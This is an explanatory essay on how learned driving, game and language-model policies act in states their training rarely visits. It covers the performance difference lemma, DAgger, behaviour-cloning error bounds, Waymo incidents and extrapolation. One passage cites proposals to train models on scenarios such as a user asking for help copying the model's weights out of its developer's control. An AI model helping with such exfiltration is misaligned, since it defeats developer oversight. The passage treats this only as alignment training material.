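# How Learned Policies Behave in States Their Training Rarely Visits

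## Why training says little about rarely visited states

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer works out from data, whereas programmers wrote the rules in older control software. Learned policies steer cars, play games and operate other software. Most come from imitation learning, which copies recorded behaviour, or from reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Both methods fit the policy to the situations that come up during training. The finished policy, usually a neural network, still returns an action for any input of the right format, including inputs from situations that came up once in training or never. Researchers in machine learning, control engineering and game theory have given rather different answers about what determines the actions in those situations and how a developer could make them acceptable.

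### States, policies and visits

For a robotaxi, the *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the position and speed of the car and of everyone near it, the traffic signals, a wet patch on the road, and a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the sensors, which leaves out the hidden cyclist. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. It can matter a good deal, since a cyclist who vanished behind the lorry two seconds ago is probably still there. A *policy* maps the latest observation or the whole history to an action or to probabilities over actions, so it treats two states the same if they look the same to the car.

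One trip is an *episode*. Each step has a reward, such as a small bonus for progress, a small penalty for harsh braking or a very large one for a collision. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, often with a discount factor γ just below 1 that shrinks the later ones. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

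The *visitation distribution* is how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. It depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, a cautious driver and a reckless one produce different distributions on the same streets. A *rarely visited state* has zero or very small probability under the visitation distribution during training.

### Who chooses the training states

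In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a driving policy is trained on the states that human drivers visit. Their recorded trips supply pairs of observation and action, and an optimiser adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded actions. Good drivers seldom end up on the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back off it. The training objective is an average over the recordings, so a kind of situation that makes up a millionth of the data gets about a millionth of the weight.

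In reinforcement learning, the policy being trained collects its own data. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) describes the usual loop: run the current policy, use the results to estimate how good each action is in each state, shift the policy towards the actions that look better, and repeat. The data therefore come from the states the current policy visits, and states it learns to avoid stop appearing. Developers counteract this with exploration (typically an occasional random action) and with a replay buffer, which stores past experience for the algorithm to train on.

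Agents that earn nearly identical returns in training may still differ considerably in states that none of them normally enters, depending on how much they explored. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 500,000 steps in a small grid world of four rooms, from 40 starting positions. They compared five schedules that phased out random actions over periods ranging from the first 50,000 steps to the whole run. Longer exploration left the training return mostly unchanged but increased the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally.

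Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed data set, with no new interaction, so the states it learns from depend on how the data were collected. For a robotaxi, the data might be logs of human drivers and older software. Unlike behaviour cloning, the method uses the recorded rewards to look for actions better than the recorded ones. If no log contains a swerve at some junction, the network can only guess the value of swerving there. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose value the network has overestimated, and no new trips correct those estimates. The original data must therefore provide *coverage*, the extent to which they include the states that matter in use.

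### What a flaw in one state costs

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity, now known as the performance difference lemma, from which one can read off exactly how much a rare state counts. It needs one more quantity. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ straight away. For any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ that begin in the same state,

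$$J^{\pi'}-J^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s}d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a}\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $d^{\pi'}$ is the visitation distribution of $\pi'$, with later visits discounted, and $\pi'(a\mid s)$ is the probability that $\pi'$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The proof replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ one step at a time; Sun (2021) writes it out line by line in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*. If $\pi'$ chooses the first action and $\pi$ chooses the rest, the expected return changes by the advantage of that first action. If $\pi'$ also chooses the second action, the return changes further by the advantage of that action in the state the first one led to. Adding these changes over the whole episode gives the right-hand side.

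Taxi trips end, so a version for episodes of $H$ steps without discounting is handier. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, gives it in a form that makes the point almost by inspection:

$$J^{\pi'}-J^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{x}d^{\pi}_{h}(x)\sum_{a}\big(\pi'_h(a\mid x)-\pi_h(a\mid x)\big)\,Q^{\pi'}_h(x,a).$$

$J$ is the expected return of an episode, $d^{\pi}_h(x)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $x$ at step $h$, and $Q^{\pi'}_h(x,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there and following $\pi'$ afterward. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi'$ a corrected copy that differs from it in a single state, so the bracket is zero in every other state. If that state can occur at most once in an episode, the remaining term is the probability of reaching it multiplied by the expected return lost by taking the wrong action there, which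 makes the loss proportional to how often the state occurs.

As an invented example, suppose an ordinary trip has a return of 100, one trip in a million meets a flooded underpass, and the policy's action there reduces the return by 10,000. This flaw lowers the average return by 0.01. Braking slightly too hard, if it reduces the return by 0.1 on every trip, lowers the average ten times as much. An optimiser can therefore raise the average return far more by smoothing the braking than by learning to handle floods.

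Training may not even detect the gain from learning about floods. It estimates the direction of improvement by averaging over sampled situations, and Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyzed the case where only a small share ρ of the samples carries any information about safety. The other samples add nothing to the average in expectation, but they add noise. Under an independence assumption that Liu and Feng think most plausible early in training, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the informative samples alone. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, that is a factor of a million. Training on only the informative samples would avoid this noise, but someone has to identify them, and they include near misses as well as crashes.

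Giving a rare state little weight is right if the goal is average return in the training environment and the state frequencies stay fixed, but those frequencies change with the policy. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which an ordinary gradient method learns to stay in one state. The share of time spent in the other falls from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, learning there nearly stops, and the average reward plateaus for a long time, although the agent needs that neglected state to do better. Sandhu and Parr describe a failure in the opposite direction. Value estimates are often badly wrong in states the current policy rarely visits, so an update can make the policy worse there. If the same update also changes the policy's actions elsewhere, the new policy may visit those states frequently.

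### One in a million

The other weakness of the reply is scale. Consider a state that occurs with probability 10⁻⁶ per episode, and a training run of 100,000 episodes. The chance that the state appears at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. More than nine such training runs in ten would contain no example of it whatever. Now deploy the policy for a billion episodes. The expected number of occurrences is 1,000.

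If a state appears in about one in a million episodes, training would need about three million episodes for a 95% chance of including it even once, and one appearance is not much to learn from. A test of 100,000 episodes would be as likely to miss the state as training of the same length. The problem is worse on real roads, where Liu and Feng estimate that it would take about 10⁸ miles of driving to record one fatal crash at the rate of human drivers.

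Rarely visited states are also numerous. If there are 10,000 of them, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of occurring on a trip, then roughly one trip in a hundred contains at least one. The training run above would include about 950 of these states and miss the rest. A policy can therefore be in *some* rarely visited state fairly often, even though each particular one is almost absent from its training data.

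### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

A state may be rare because the policy avoids it, or because nothing in the training environment leads there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate these cases with a small probability threshold α:

- *On-policy* states are those that the trained policy encounters with probability greater than α from its starting states.
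- *Off-policy* states are reachable, meaning that some policy encounters them with probability greater than α, but the trained policy does not.
- *Unreachable* states are valid states of the environment that no policy encounters with probability greater than α.

In one illustration, an agent on a grid starts from a fixed cell and moves right or diagonally right at every step. The cells on its usual route are on-policy, and the other cells it could have reached are off-policy. The upper left corner is unreachable, though an agent placed there could still get to the goal. For a robotaxi trained in a simulator of one city, the wrong side of the road is off-policy, and a street in another city is unreachable. Random pixels do not count as an unreachable state, because they do not depict any state of the environment.

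The division depends on the finished policy, not its training history, so the agent may well have passed through an off-policy state during early exploration. If the threshold α is one in a million, a tornado that crosses the road on one trip in ten million, however the car drives, counts as unreachable even though it does happen. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions gives it any non-zero probability, so the tornado would count as reachable under their definition. The difference is harmless in a grid world, but a fleet that makes a billion trips would meet about a hundred such tornadoes. For most purposes, the important states are the *reachable but unvisited* ones, which some policy could reach in the training environment but the trained policy almost never does. Witty and colleagues tested agents in such states in the Atari game Amidar, among other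 conditions, and found the agents brittle.

### How a deployed policy gets there

A policy can reach rarely visited states in four ways, and there are recent examples of each from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The accounts show how a car comes to be in an unusual state, but none establishes that sparse training data caused the behaviour.

The simplest way for a policy to reach a rarely visited state is by chance, when it acts as usual and something improbable happens. For example, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, which led to one of the recalls listed in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

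A policy can also reach rarely visited states through its own errors. A slight steering mistake puts the car where the recorded drivers seldom were, so the policy has less data behind its next action and is more likely to make another mistake. The recall that Waymo filed in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes partly resembles this pattern. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car could enter a closed lane and then continue driving in it.

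Other agents create unusual states too. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan mentions a car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The Straits Times reports another case, in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. These people meant the cars no harm, but an opponent in a game may look for the states that a policy handles badly. How often a state came up in training then doesn't indicate how often it will come up in play.

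Finally, the environment can change. During a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals in one day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The calculations above assumed that episodes were independent, each with the same small probability of trouble. A blackout breaks that assumption because it brings a rare state to thousands of junctions at once. Expansion changes the environment more gradually. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever.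 So are its glitches* (2026) connects the company's spread to 15 US cities with a series of situations the cars were not prepared for.

### Five views

People working on this problem disagree about how to get acceptable actions in these states. Some think training must include the states, either in the real world or in simulation. Waymo (2026), for example, simulates tornadoes and flooded streets. Others rely on *extrapolation*, what a trained network outputs on inputs unlike its training data. They hold that networks extend what they learned in regular ways, even though the data alone don't determine the action in an unvisited state. More cautious engineers would have the policy avoid unfamiliar states, hand control to a human, or switch to a *fallback action* such as stopping. Some want a *robustness requirement*, a condition that the policy must meet throughout a stated set of states or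 environments and not only on average. Others take the game-theoretic view that play must be rational after every history, including histories that would never occur if all the players followed their strategies.

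## The view that training must visit the states

On the view that training must visit the states, a policy's action in a state is dependable only if training has corrected the policy there or in a very similar state. If no recording shows a car getting off the kerb, for example, then no steering angle on the kerb ever affected the training objective, and the network would output a good one only by luck. Developers should therefore work out which states the policy will encounter in use, collect data in them, and supply the right action or at least a reward.

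Hardly anyone disputes that training data from a state helps a policy in that state, but people disagree about how much goes wrong without it. The best-known argument that a great deal goes wrong is about behaviour cloning.

### How small errors compound

A task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. An expert and a cloned policy both act deterministically. In the states the expert visits at step $t$, the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

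Until its first mistake the clone does exactly what the expert would have done, so it stays in the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the clone may be somewhere the expert never was, where the training data put no limit on its errors. In the worst case it pays the full cost at that step and at every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

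$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert. Ross and Bagnell published this bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the cost really does grow at this rate.

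For example, let the clone err with probability 0.01 per step over 100 steps, and suppose that one mistake makes every later step wrong. Step $t$ is then wrong unless the first $t$ steps all went well, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With one error per thousand steps, if the policy never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it.

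The gap between 37 and 1 comes entirely from what happens after a mistake. Ross and colleagues measure this with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the action makes a car drift half a metre, $u$ is small, but if it sends the car off a bridge, $u$ is close to $T$ and training on what to do next will not help. They prove that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ *in the states it visits* has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$. Behaviour cloning gives no direct control over that error rate, because all its data come from the expert's states.

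### Letting the policy find the states

Developers can create the missing data artificially. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van. Pomerleau shifted the recorded road images sideways, so that the van appeared to be off-centre, and paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the van back. This works if the developer can guess what the policy's mistakes will look like.

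DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, removes the need to guess which states a learned policy will visit. Ross and colleagues tested it on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space.

1. A human drives a lap, and the developer fits a first policy to the recorded pairs of image and steering angle.
2. That policy drives the next lap. It drifts towards the edge, where the human never was.
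3. The human labels each image from this lap with the steering they would have chosen. These labels don't move the kart.
4. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

In a variant, the expert also controls a random fraction of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data set with states that later policies will never reach.

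The guarantee compares the trained policies with the single policy that, in hindsight, would have made the fewest errors on the states from all rounds. If that policy's error rate is $\varepsilon_N$, then after roughly $uT$ rounds at least one trained policy has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. This bound grows linearly with $T$ if $u$ stays small.

This approach is useful only if several conditions hold. Mistakes must be recoverable, or $u$ is as large as $T$ and the quadratic bound returns. One policy must be able to do well on all the collected states, or $\varepsilon_N$ is large. The expert has to give sensible labels in strange states, including ones a competent person would never get into. The proof also relies on a training method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed policy, which Ross and colleagues get from a strongly convex loss. Linear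 models can satisfy that condition, but deep networks generally don't. With only a few trajectories per round, the number of rounds in the basic bound rises to the order of $u^2T^2$. The method also requires letting a half-trained policy act, which is fine in a video game but risky on a public road.

The experiments fit the theory well. On the kart track, plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, since the human's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy often got stuck when Mario ended up right against one. DAgger's training included that position, and its policies learned to get out of it. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the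 input in that task, the previous letter, depends on the policy's output.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a game against an opponent. The team trained nine pursuer policies, each to catch a particular type of evader, and a classifier to recognise the evader and choose the matching pursuer. When the classifier was trained on games that each used a single pursuer policy throughout, its accuracy began to fall after about five steps of use, because its switching between pursuers created histories unlike those in the training games. DAgger-style training on the classifier's own histories removed the decline and raised the return by about 8%.

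They also let the classifier run the pursuit before revealing the evader's true type and switching to the matching pursuer. Later switches gave lower returns. Lost time and a worse position presumably explain part of that decline. But the selection method with the highest return, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, often chose a pursuer other than the matching one. This suggests that the matching policy was frequently a poor choice in positions it hadn't practised.

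DAgger addresses states that the policy reaches through its own errors, but its guarantee is still an average over visited states. A flooded underpass that appears on one trip in a million will almost certainly not appear in twenty rounds of DAgger.

### When cloning is enough, and when it is much worse

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the penalty comes from how the older analysis measured error. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the policy the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the expert's action. This is also the usual loss for language models. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

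$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. Episode length does not appear in the formula, but if every step carries a reward, $R$ grows with episode length and the shortfall is linear in length.

The proof depends on the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because they visit the same states until they first disagree, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. In the worked example, it was 63% over 100 steps and would have kept rising in longer episodes. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss keeps it below a bound that doesn't depend on episode length.

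That result requires an expert that the network can represent and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. Under those conditions, no method that queries the expert interactively does better across all problems. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic penalty can return, and DAgger can help again. In the paper's experiments, longer episodes brought no significant penalty in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. But the imitator in those tasks had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert. A network that imitates a human driver may not be able to represent the driver's policy. In a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences required a more complex expert, the imitator's shortfall grew with length.

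Foster and colleagues also construct problems where interaction helps enormously. In one, a single state reveals which of two experts the learner is imitating. Neither the expert nor DAgger ever visits that state, so cloning and DAgger both learn slowly, while a learner that deliberately visits it identifies the expert almost at once. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it supports a stronger form of the coverage view, in which the useful states may be ones that neither the expert nor the current policy would enter.

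Continuous actions make the problem harder. A clone can match "brake" or "don't brake" exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off, so the chance of some disagreement in an episode is close to 1 and the argument above gives no useful bound. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance dies away by itself. In some of these systems, the clone's error in use is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

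The construction uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilising the system it is in, so that small errors grow exponentially. The result holds for offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. This is a worst-case result, though, and Foster and colleagues found no such growth in their walking task, which had continuous actions.

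In stable systems, the learner can avoid exponential error growth by using a less simple policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no algorithm learning only from expert recordings can avoid this growth in the worst case. Cloning still works in unstable systems if the expert keeps the system steady and visits sufficiently spread-out states. This is probably the coverage view's best theoretical support.

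*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a method for collecting demonstrations. During some demonstrations, the developer adds random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. The disturbances that the system amplifies most produce the largest deviations, which makes the data most informative where errors would grow. The developer leaves the other demonstrations free of noise, because a policy trained only on noisy ones learns a slightly displaced course.

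In their theory, one round of this is enough, without querying the expert again, as long as the expert can recover from small disturbances. In a simulated running task, it did about as well as DAgger-type methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies moved so badly that they collected poor data. So training has to cover states near good behaviour, but the learner doesn't have to visit them itself.

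### Language models and their own mistakes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", usually works like behaviour cloning: the teacher writes texts and the student learns to predict them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the familiar result that, after an early mistake the teacher would never make, the student moves further and further from its training data. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case bound for this setting that is again quadratic in the length of the text.

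In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher grades. The usual objective, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets it out, is to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\pi_S(x)\,\bigl(\log\pi_S(x)-\log\pi_T(x)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_S(x)$ and $\pi_T(x)$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to a text $x$. The sum weights each text by how often the student writes it. Text that the teacher finds unlikely raises the objective, so training makes it rarer. This is close to DAgger, with a teacher that can grade every token without tiring. It also has DAgger's blind spot, because there is little direct penalty for failing to learn a good approach that the student never tries.

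Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that Thinking Machines' student model reached 70% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 1,800 GPU hours of training, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. These figures measure the compute needed to reach an average score, not reliability in rare states.

Visiting the student's own states doesn't help if the corrections there are bad. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model given extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Across five models that reason at length before answering, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms. One plausible explanation is that a teacher that has seen the solution favours steps that a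 student without it cannot find. DAgger worked in Mario even though the expert there also had privileged information, including the full internal state of the game. Privileged information isn't always a problem, then, but the student must be able to work out the right action from what it can observe.

Existing training data sometimes supplies the labels DAgger needs. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that answers questions by looking up several passages in turn, where a wrong passage stays in the query for all later steps. The training set already lists the correct passages for each question, so the right next step is known after any mistake. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents that work on real software projects over many turns, with a stronger model as the expert.

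A developer can also write recovery examples, much as Pomerleau did with shifted images. Each example starts with a mistake, such as a wrong line of algebra or the opening words of an answer the model should have refused to give, and then corrects it. The training loss should cover only the correction, because otherwise the model also learns to make the mistake. In reinforcement learning, the developer can start some episodes from awkward states, as Self-Trajectory Augmentation does with states from the agent's own past.

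### Exploration also helps in states that training cannot reach

Training cannot visit every state, but there is some evidence that data helps beyond the states it came from. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested their grid-world agents from 40 new starting positions with wall layouts that never occurred in training, so no sequence of actions in training could have led there. Longer exploration helped in these unreachable states as well as in the reachable ones.

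To find out why, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the early layers of trained networks, which turn the picture of the grid into internal features, and retrained the rest on a narrow set of states from near-optimal play. The networks recovered their earlier performance in unfamiliar states, and those with more varied original training still did better. The benefit therefore seems to come from the features that networks learn from varied data. The test was simple, with a nine-by-nine grid, three actions and full visibility. The unfamiliar layouts also came from the same generator as the familiar ones, so even an unreachable state could look very much like a training state.

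### Too many histories to visit

The main objection to the coverage view is that the number of possible histories grows too fast for any programme of data collection to keep up. If ten distinguishable things can happen at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories of 20 steps, and a fleet that made a billion 20-step trips would cover at most one in a hundred billion of them. Each extra step multiplies the total by ten.

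Defenders reply that training need only cover the *kinds* of state that matter. Most of those histories differ in ways that don't affect the right action, such as the colour of the parked cars. The bound of Foster and colleagues gives this some mathematical support, since the number of episodes needed depends on how many policies the learner must choose among, not on how many histories exist. But the bound concerns average performance in the situations the expert meets, and a rare kind of state contributes almost nothing to that average.

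*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on how AI systems might carry good judgement into new situations, illustrates the reply by picturing the training data as an island on a map. If a network learns to recognise forks from examples that include three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, a gap with training data on nearly every side. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because its material and shape are familiar but its number of tines, which matters, is outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out at sea. The essay recommends adding examples in the lakes and bays, and varying irrelevant details so that the network learns to ignore them. For a language model, this would mean generating many scenarios around a few critical decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of its developer's control.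 It might be enough for these scenarios to make up a small share of the training data, though the essay leaves open how much of the problem they would solve.

I find the reply persuasive about colours and parked cars, but it needs someone to know which kinds of state matter.

Being right up against an obstacle wasn't an obvious kind of state to train on until Mario got stuck there. DAgger finds such states through the policy's own failures, and adversarial training searches for failures on purpose. Neither method will find a city-wide blackout unless the simulator can produce one, so a designer has to think of it first. Even a well-chosen training set leaves gaps between its examples, and what the policy does in those gaps depends on how the network extrapolates.

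## The view that networks extend what they learned in regular ways

Suppose every recorded trip through a junction took place in dry weather. A policy that drives through at 40 km/h in all weather fits those recordings perfectly, but so do policies that slow to 20 or speed up to 80 in the rain. This is *underdetermination*, in which many policies fit the same training data but differ elsewhere. Because the data cannot determine which of these policies training produces, the result depends on the *inductive bias* of the training process, which comes from the network's architecture, the optimiser, the starting weights and any earlier training on other data (pretraining). An unsuitable bias can produce a policy with a wrong goal that happened to match the right one in training, or one that relies on correlations created by its own behaviour.

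People who rely on extrapolation accept all of this. They argue that inductive bias is regular enough that a developer who understands it can predict roughly what a network will do in an unvisited state, and can choose an architecture or a pretraining set that makes the result acceptable. Deep learning would hardly work otherwise, since even an ordinary test photograph differs from every training photograph. It is harder to say how far the regularity extends, but one can work it out exactly in a simple setting.

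### Many controllers with the same training cost

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a textbook problem from control engineering. The state $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it changes according to

$$x_h = A\,x_{h-1} + B\,u_{h-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ describes what the system does when left alone, $u$ is the action, and $B$ describes the action's effect. The policy is a *linear controller*, $u = Kx$, and training adjusts the entries of the matrix $K$. The cost of an episode is the sum of the squared lengths of its states, so the controller should bring the state to zero and keep it there. Actions cost nothing, and $B$ is such that the right action can bring any state to zero in one step. Averaged over a set $S$ of starting states, the training cost is

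$$J(K;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_0\in S}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\big\|(A+BK)^h x_0\big\|^2 .$$

The controller cannot change the $h=0$ term. The other terms are all zero exactly when $(A+BK)x_0=0$ for every starting state in $S$, or equivalently when $Kx_0=-B^{-1}Ax_0$. Any $K$ that meets this condition minimizes the training cost.

With five dimensions and one starting state, $K$ has 25 entries but the condition supplies only five equations, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. Infinitely many controllers therefore have the same training cost. One brings every state to zero in a single step. Another applies no control in directions at right angles to the training state, and others push states in those directions away from zero.

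### Which controller gradient descent picks

Razin and colleagues start from $K=0$ and update $K$ by exact gradient descent on the training cost. Each row of the gradient is a linear combination of states visited during training, so the rows of $K$ can change only within the span of those states. For any state orthogonal to all of them, the controller's action stays at its initial value of zero.

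If a system stays put when left alone ($A$ and $B$ are both the identity matrix), training from one starting state moves the state only along a single line. The trained controller does nothing in any other direction, so it does not extrapolate at all.

Now let $A$ shift the state around in a circle, from the first direction to the second, then to the third, and from the last back to the first. The controller does nothing at the start of training, so the first episode carries the state through every direction, and the gradient from that one episode corrects $K$ in all of them. With a suitable learning rate, a single step reaches the minimum of the training cost. To measure extrapolation, Razin and colleagues take the squared length of the state after one controlled step from an unseen starting direction, average it over those directions, and divide by the same average for the controller that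 does nothing there. They prove that

$$\text{ratio}\;\le\;\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation. For $D=5$, the bound is $64/100=0.64$ with 5-step episodes and $64/2500\approx0.026$ with 45-step episodes.

The gradient explains the improvement. In a 5-step episode, the state reaches the fifth direction only at the last action, which affects only one later state, so the gradient there is small. After training, one controlled step leaves 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the length of a state that starts in the second, third, fourth and fifth direction, respectively. The bound is the square of the largest fraction, 0.64, and the actual average ratio is 0.30. Over 45 steps, the state cycles through the directions nine times, the remaining fractions fall to between 4% and 16%, and the average ratio is 0.012.

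Few real systems visit every direction so neatly, so Razin and colleagues also analysed systems with random entries in $A$. They proved that one gradient step gives some extrapolation on average in these systems, but the guaranteed improvement is tiny, about one part in 65 billion for $D=H=5$ at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. In experiments with the same $D$ and $H$, full training gave substantial extrapolation, though often less than in the circular system. The theorem therefore correctly predicts that extrapolation occurs, but not how much.

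In the circular system, gradient descent picks a better controller than the one with the smallest weights, which does nothing in unseen directions. Ordinary supervised learning would suggest a different outcome, because in linear regression gradient descent from zero picks the solution with the smallest weights.

The pattern also held for small neural networks that learned to hold a pendulum upright or keep a simulated quadcopter at a set height. An untrained network gives almost no torque or thrust, so early in training both machines fell and passed through states below their starting points. The trained networks recovered almost perfectly from lower starting points that training had never used. Razin and colleagues also built networks that do well from the training starts and badly from the lower ones, which shows that doing well from the training starts doesn't by itself ensure recovery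 from the lower ones.

This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it may sound, because the "unseen" states are unseen only as starting points. Early in training, the system passed through states like them. The result still explains how a policy can act well in states it no longer visits, and it fits the grid-world finding of Weltevrede and colleagues that longer exploration helps there. It also means that inductive bias works partly by changing the data. In a toy model, *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) found that a fixed random network produces long, fairly straight trajectories, whereas drawing a new random network at every step produces wandering ones, so the architecture affects which states early training enters.

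### Drifting towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs such as photographs, which consist of thousands of numbers, became less familiar, networks' outputs tended to drift towards the best constant prediction. This is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier it is how common each class was in training, and for a network that predicts a number under squared error it is the mean of the training targets. The popular belief had been that networks respond to unfamiliar inputs of this kind erratically and with great confidence.

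They tested 8 datasets, with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by different customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

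Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds bias terms, which are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few directions in feature space that training inputs use. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller, and it shrinks further with each layer. By the final layer, the bias terms dominate the output, and on their own they produce something close to the best constant.

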